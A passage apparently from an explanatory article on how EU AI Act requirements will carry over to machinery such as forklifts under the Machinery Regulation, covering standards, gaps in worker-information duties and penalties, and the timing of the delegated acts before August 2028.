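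Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can follow those written for the AI Act and gain a presumption of conformity. Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can explain a legal requirement but cannot add a protection that the law lacks. The only standard finished so far does not specify how many people a detector may miss.

The unions' concern is better founded for the period after August 2028. The Commission has to transfer the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 and those on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. The list omits the AI Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, including employers' duty to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. General workplace safety law still applies to employers, but this duty will not cover the forklift. The list also omits the AI Act's fines, so each country will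 set its own penalties under the Machinery Regulation.

A missed deadline would also affect these products differently. The duties for lifts and medical devices start on August 2, 2028, whether or not the standards are ready, but nothing new starts for forklifts until the Commission's delegated acts apply. Parliament and the Council of the EU have two months to object to the acts and can extend that by another two. To be sure of meeting the August date, the Commission therefore has to adopt them by about the start of April 2028.
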